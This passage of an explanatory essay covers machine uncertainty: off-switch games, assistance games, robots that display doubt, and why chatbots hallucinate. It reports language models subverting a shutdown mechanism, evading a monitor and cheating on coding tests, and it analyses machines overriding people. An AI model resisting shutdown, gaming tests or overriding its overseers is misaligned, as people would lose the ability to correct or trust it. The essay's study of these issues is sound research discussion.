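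But the person may make mistakes. If they judge wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring falls to 8 - 12*e*, which beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. Whether deferring is better also depends on how sure the robot is that the action is good. The table varies only this and keeps the payoffs the same.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate below which deferring is better |
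|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure has almost nothing to gain from asking, and will override anyone who errs more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving picture of human error, in which people mostly slip up when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

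σ² × *S* - |μ| × *P*

where *S* measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's true value, and *P* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer, and erratic judgement weakens it. A robot with no uncertainty at all will defer only to someone who never errs.

People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the child should not have an off switch. But the car has to judge correctly whether its passenger is competent to use one, because the same reasoning would lead an overconfident machine to ignore a competent adult.

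The robot in the model is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Making it as unsure as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want is of no use to them. In the model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the objective. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed there and then decide for itself.

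### What the machine knows and the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a program helps someone delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the program has information about which of the two its code will work on. New code crashes the old system, a loss of 5, while old code simply fails on the new one, a loss of 1. Code that matches the system gains 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. The user's expected gain is 1 if the program always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code.

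So a helpful program may bypass even a perfectly rational user. The user is better off on average, but has lost some control. If the program could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that letting the program and user exchange only a little information, or telling the user more, can make the program defer less. This weakens the case for relying on uncertainty with very capable machines, which are likely to know many things their users don't.

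### Russell's reply

Sean Carroll, the host of Mindscape, asked Russell whether such machines would "grow old and crotchety" as they learned more. Russell doubts that they could ever learn enough to be certain. For example, no one has changed the colour of the sky, so there is no evidence about which colour people would like best. People don't fully know their own preferences either. Russell, for example, had never tried durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, and could not say whether he would love or hate it.

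Russell also argues that a machine using Bayes' theorem becomes certain only when it is correct. It could then safely stop asking, like P. G. Wodehouse's Jeeves, who knows what his employer wants better than the employer does. The weak point in his reply is that this holds only if the machine starts by allowing for every pattern of preferences that people might have, which he admits is "a tall order". For example, if Ellis pushes the arm down because it blocks his view of the door, a robot that models preferences only in terms of height, tilt and path length will infer that he cares about height, and each further push will make it more certain.

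Human behaviour can also mislead a machine about what people value. Russell points out that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would infer that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might nudge them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Jackson worries about shortcuts, and a tutor that learned from students who kept asking for solutions could infer that they wanted nothing else. Russell fears that people may become "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over. He writes that the machines might offer to stand back, but exertion is tiring, and people may design them to be a little more helpful than is good for anyone. Even an AI that defers perfectly could therefore weaken its users' thinking.

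### From toy worlds to language models

In 2020 Russell told Carroll that researchers had tested these ideas only "in tiny little worlds". In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tried a much larger one, training an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house the player had in mind. The game had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. The assistant estimates which block belongs in each position, predicts what the player will do next, and uses both to plan its actions. When it built walls too high and the player knocked out one block, it removed the other extra blocks, much as the robot arm stayed low after one push.

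Real players needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that the approach can work with a vast number of possible goals. But the players could see a blueprint of the Minecraft house they were building, and people rarely want something so definite from a chatbot.

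Chatbots typically learn differently, from people who rate or compare their answers. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rating one reply at a time discourages a model from hedging or asking what the user means. They only sketch how assistance games might replace this method. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find a further problem with forced comparisons. Someone who must choose between two answers they can't rank may choose differently next time. The model interprets this inconsistency as irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer to that person. The paper also proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they value.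 An ordinary neural network gives only a single best prediction, which is not enough.

Work from 2026 has begun to apply the idea to language models, mainly to decide when they should ask a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the hidden objective is the user's intent, written in ordinary language. Its experiments use another language model as the user, so they can't show how well the method works with real people. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer moves the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal, and describes the ability to seek clarification as still "underdeveloped" in such systems. Both papers deal only with uncertainty about a particular request, so a model could ask excellent questions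 about which flight to book and still resist someone who tried to stop it halfway through.

Benavoli and colleagues report that several leading language models have sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Uncertainty may not be the only remedy. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes rewriting the goal itself so that the system accepts changes to it. In one experiment, language models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Prompting them with the rewritten goal stopped them from trying to avoid shutdown, though they still cheated about 90 per cent of the time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another proposal, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Such agents would not need to be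 unsure of their objective. Dragan told Jackson that uncertainty is "the key foundation upon which alignment can rest", but these proposals suggest that alignment could rest on other foundations too.

### Humility in people and machines

Jackson and the scientists she meets often describe these machines in human terms. Dragan speaks of making AI "a little bit more humble", and Skeptic's *Stuart Russell — Human Compatible*, a 2020 podcast page, calls such machines "humble, altruistic". Russell also described people in machine terms, telling Jackson that they too are "not born with fixed reward functions".

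Jackson distinguishes probability from felt uncertainty, which limits the comparison, because the machine has only probability, with no racing heart or jolt of wakefulness. Still, being unsure serves a similar function in both, leaving person and machine open to changing course when new evidence arrives. For example, the surgeon in Toronto stopped when he saw what looked like bile duct, and the robot arm stayed low after a push.

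Even so, the two cases differ in what is uncertain. The surgeon was unsure which structure he had cut, but he had no doubt that he should remove the tumour and keep his patient safe. He was uncertain about the world, which is the kind of uncertainty Pearl gave to machines. Russell's machine is more like the sixteen-year-old in his example, who has to choose between becoming a coal miner and becoming a librarian with no real idea which would suit them. The surgeon also realised that his whole picture of the anatomy might be wrong, whereas the robot arm can only adjust the weights of features that its designers chose. Adjusting those weights cannot reveal that the list of features leaves out what Ellis cares about.

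Jackson hopes that people will learn from AI that is unsure of its aims. In her 2023 essay, she reports that some of the scientists building such AI felt inspired to become humbler and more honest. She also imagines a household robot that stops to ask how its owner would like the coffee, and thinks that living with one might change how people see technology. So far she has only anecdotes to support this. People could follow a machine's example only if it showed its uncertainty, and a robot arm that silently changes course gives its user little to learn from. The people who pushed such an arm in the laboratory found it no easier to predict.

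## AI that shows its doubt and makes people think

Jackson also wants AI to be "openly uncertain", showing people what it is unsure of. The arm that carried Ellis's mug did not do this. She argues that people who work with a machine need to know what it does not know, as well as the goal and data that went into it.

### Doubt that people can feel

At Virginia Tech, the roboticist Dylan Losey let Jackson guide a five-foot robot arm as it drew a line down a table. The arm has three sets of inflatable bands, at its base, in the middle and near the end. Each band in a set stands for one feature of the task, such as the angle of the claw, and inflates when the robot is unsure about that feature. "You can actually touch the robot's uncertainty," Losey says in Jackson's essay for Skeptic. Every set gives the same signals, so Jackson could feel them wherever she put her hands.

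In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2022), Losey and his collaborators tested whether such bands help people teach a robot. They trained an arm on expert demonstrations of tasks such as clearing a table, but left out the first or last part of each task so they knew where the robot would be unsure. Ten people guided the arm through each task once to find the gap, then again to teach only the part they thought was missing. They did this with bands wrapped around the arm, with bands lying flat on the table, and with a percentage on a screen. With the wrapped bands, people taught faster than with either alternative, and the robot's uncertainty fell furthest. However, they were not significantly better at finding the gap than with the screen.

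A second experiment, with 12 people and a mock welding task, used the layout that Jackson tried. People again finished sooner than they did with a screen, because they did not have to stop and look up, but their demonstrations were no more accurate. Eight of the 12 liked this layout best. Nobody preferred a version that gave each feature its own place on the arm, which forced people to keep moving their hands.

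These experiments are a good guide to where a signal should go, but weaker evidence that showing doubt helps at all, because every version they compared showed it. The welding study included a run without a signal, but everyone did that run first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice. In the table-clearing study, the researchers measured how much the robot's uncertainty fell, and a more confident robot is not necessarily better at clearing a table.

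The bands also convey uncertainty only coarsely. In a separate test on a stationary pipe, people needed a difference of about 0.235 pounds per square inch to pick the higher of two pressures three times out of four. The arm represents uncertainty from 0 to 100 per cent over a range of 2 pounds per square inch, so the smallest difference people could reliably feel corresponds to about 12 percentage points, and someone holding the arm would struggle to tell 60 per cent from 50.

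### A threshold nobody sees

Julian Hough, a British computer scientist, asked Jackson to imagine a police robot that is 60 per cent confident it has found its suspect, and whose designers have programmed it to act on anything above 50 per cent. If its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot is right, the robot would have the wrong person in 40 of 100 such cases. An officer who sees only that the robot has acted cannot tell these cases from ones in which it was 99 per cent sure. Hough argues that the doubt still exists but is "hidden by system designers".

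The designers have also made a moral choice. Suppose that stopping the right person is worth 1 point, stopping nobody is worth 0, and stopping an innocent person costs *L* points. At 60 per cent confidence, acting is worth

0.6 - 0.4 × *L*

which is positive only if *L* is below 1.5. In general, a threshold of *t* makes sense when a mistake costs *t*/(1 - *t*) points. A threshold of 50 per cent therefore treats a wrongful stop as no worse than a correct one is good, while someone who considers it nine times as bad should insist on 90 per cent. If the robot displayed its 60 per cent, the officer could apply a stricter standard than the designers did.

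But a calibrated number can still be useless. If 60 per cent of the people the robot flagged were real suspects, it could attach "60 per cent" to every one of them and be perfectly calibrated, but the officer couldn't use that number to choose between them. To be useful, the number has to vary with the evidence in each case.

### Many candidates instead of one

A system can also express uncertainty by offering several answers. Jackson's example is the Generative Flow Network, a kind of model that Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in Canada have used to look for antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that might become new antibiotics. Each chain can have up to 50 amino acids, and there are 20 kinds, so there are roughly 20⁵⁰ possible chains.

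The network builds a chain one amino acid at a time. A conventional optimiser looks for the chain with the highest predicted score, whereas a Generative Flow Network learns to produce each chain with a probability proportional to its score. If three chains scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the optimiser would always return the first, while the network would return them about 50, 44 and 6 per cent of the time. A chemist would then have a second promising chain in case the prediction for the first is wrong.

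*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (2022) found that the network's peptides were significantly more diverse and more novel than those of rival methods. In *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022), the network scored 0.932 on its 100 best candidates, almost the same as the strongest rival's 0.938. But turning one of the network's peptides into another took about 22 single-letter changes on average, compared with 12 for the rival's.

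These results come from computer simulations, so they don't show that the peptides kill bacteria. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) still used the peptide task as a benchmark for comparing algorithms. A varied list also leaves out how likely any one candidate is to work, so it is more useful to a chemist who can test a hundred candidates than to an officer dealing with one person.

### Why chatbots guess

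Jackson did much of this research in 2022, before chatbots became common. Chatbots make her concern more pressing because they answer almost any question in the same fluent tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

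Kalai and colleagues trace such errors first to pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that rarely appears in that text. They prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Developers can then train the model to answer "I don't know", so false answers aren't inevitable in a finished product.

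Most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting doubt. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth might score it lower than an answer containing a made-up claim. Developers tune and choose models by their scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

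OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how misleading such scores can be by comparing two of the company's models on short factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when it answered | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% | -4 |
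| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% | -51 |

By the usual measure, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the more careful model. Even that model was wrong more often than right when it chose to answer.

Training on human ratings also rewards models for sounding sure, much as it rewards flattery, because raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, models may already have part of what Jackson asks for, and developers would mainly need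 to stop training them to hide it.

### How well newer models know their limits

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer. A question might come with the instruction to answer only if more than 75 per cent confident, because each error loses three points. The arithmetic is the same as for the police robot, except that the question now states the threshold.

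The journal version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was higher, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better to decline every question.

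The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage developers from using a helpful safeguard. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's errors but lowered its accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who cares about accuracy scores would leave the safeguard out. When the instructions stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

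Models have since improved. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, includes an index that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones but not refusals. Scores run from -100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Among the newer models listed, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

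Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Together with its index of 46, this implies that it answered about 22 per cent of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10 per cent. So when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three. Earlier in 2026 the lowest such rate was 17 per cent, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that today's systems "lack a sense of when they should be confident or uncertain". That goes a little too far, because models decline to answer more often when mistakes carry a higher penalty. But when one of the best models does answer, a user still can't assume the answer is reliable.

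### Whether people heed the doubt

An accurate warning helps only if people act on it. Jackson reports an experiment in which a robot voiced uncertainty about a moral dilemma, and people who met it in person judged it more intelligent than one that claimed to be sure. She doesn't name the researchers, but her description matches an experiment in which 91 people heard Pepper, a humanoid robot, present a dilemma and announce its decision. Pepper sounded either certain or uncertain, and was either in the room or on video. These differences changed what people thought of the robot but not what they decided.

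The second result matters more for Jackson's case because she wants doubt to make people think for themselves. A robot that seems cleverer for admitting doubt could even lead them to trust its next answer more. But a moral dilemma has no agreed solution, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would stop people from accepting a plain error, the main danger of automation bias.

Another experiment did not find that people think better of a robot that expresses doubt. Stellmach and Lindner, in *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, showed 80 people a video of a robotic head discussing whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. In both versions the robot said it would push him, but in one it hesitated, looked away and added "I think" and "probably". People rated the robot's competence almost identically in the two versions,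 at 2.80 and 2.81 out of 5. This doesn't flatly contradict Jackson's example, since participants only watched a video and most of them disagreed with the robot's choice.

People may even have blamed the unsure robot more. Among the 53 people who had never heard of the dilemma, the median blame was 5 out of 5 for the unsure robot and 3.5 for the sure one. Stellmach and Lindner singled out this group only after the difference among all 80 participants had narrowly missed statistical significance, so the finding needed a second test. In their follow-up article, also called *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, they again report that people new to the dilemma blamed the unsure robot more, and suggest that this was because it seemed more human. If the same holds for commercial products, a company that fears blame has a reason to make its AI sound sure.

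The people who taught Losey's arm used its doubt to see which part of the task to teach. Pepper's listeners couldn't use its hesitation in a similar way. Many chatbot hedges have the same weakness. A notice that the AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it gives the reader no reason to check one answer more than another. If a chatbot said it was sure of a name but not of a date, the reader would at least know to check the date.

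It would also help users to know what kind of doubt a chatbot is expressing, which "I'm not sure" doesn't tell them. On the Artificiality podcast in March 2025, Jackson distinguished between what people can't know and what they don't yet know. A chatbot that lacks someone's birthday should send the user to a better source, whereas one asked who will win an election in ten years should say that no source can settle it.

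Stated confidence can be wrong, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chances of being correct. Suppose the police robot announced 60 per cent confidence but was right only 45 per cent of the time. It would be acting below its own threshold, and an officer who believed the figure might feel more comfortable about a wrongful stop than if the robot had given no number. Designers therefore need to check a system's stated confidence against how often it is right before they show that confidence to anyone.

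### Friction and exams

Jackson looks to more than machines to make people think. In her 2026 essay, she welcomes growing interest in friction, a deliberate step or delay that makes a user stop before acting. She hopes it will slow snap judgements and make people less rude to each other online.

Her evidence is a study in which new users of a meditation app preferred a version with compulsory beginner tutorials to one that let them start at once. She doesn't say who conducted it. As she describes it, the study measured which version people liked. The result counters the commercial objection that users will always reject a product that slows them down, but it doesn't show that the tutorials made anyone meditate better or judge more carefully. People might also welcome a tutorial, which gives beginners something they want, but resent a pause before sending an angry message, which doesn't.

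Friction would probably work best if designers used it sparingly. A delay before every chatbot answer would soon become as easy to ignore as a standard warning. Designers could instead ask people to check only the doubtful answers, but this would require better calibration, so that a model's confidence reliably indicates which answers are doubtful.

Institutions that bring back oral and handwritten exams add the friction themselves instead of relying on a product to do it. Students can still use AI to prepare, but they know they will have to take the exam without it. This gives them a reason to ask for explanations instead of solutions, as most of the Middlebury students did before a test. An oral examiner can also ask follow-up questions, which makes it harder to pass off a memorised answer as understanding.

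But taking AI out of the exam room does not by itself teach students to admit what they don't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most human exams reward bluffing for the same reason that AI benchmarks do, because a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine avoid this by deducting marks for errors, as the American SAT once did. If universities want students to have the awareness of their limits that Jackson values, how they mark an exam may matter as much as whether students write it by hand.

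### The "I don't know robot"

Jackson told the Templeton Ideas Podcast in November 2023 that the idea of an "I don't know robot" had made her "more hopeful about technology than anything" she had come across in a long time. She reasons that technology already shapes what people think it means to know something. If people have learned from instant answers that knowledge is instant, they might learn otherwise from the household robot that asks about the coffee and expects its owner to be a little unsure too. She also hopes it would weaken the habit of seeing the human brain as an inferior computer.

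The Pepper experiment relates to this hope. The researchers asked people what they decided and how certain they were, and found that the robot's manner did not affect their decision-making. But one short meeting is a weak test of an idea about living with a machine for years. A fair test would give some households an assistant that shows its doubt and others one that always sounds sure, then measure months later how both groups handle an unfamiliar problem without the assistant.

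People might pick up the robot's habit of asking before acting, or they might rely on it to flag uncertainty and stop checking anything it has not marked.
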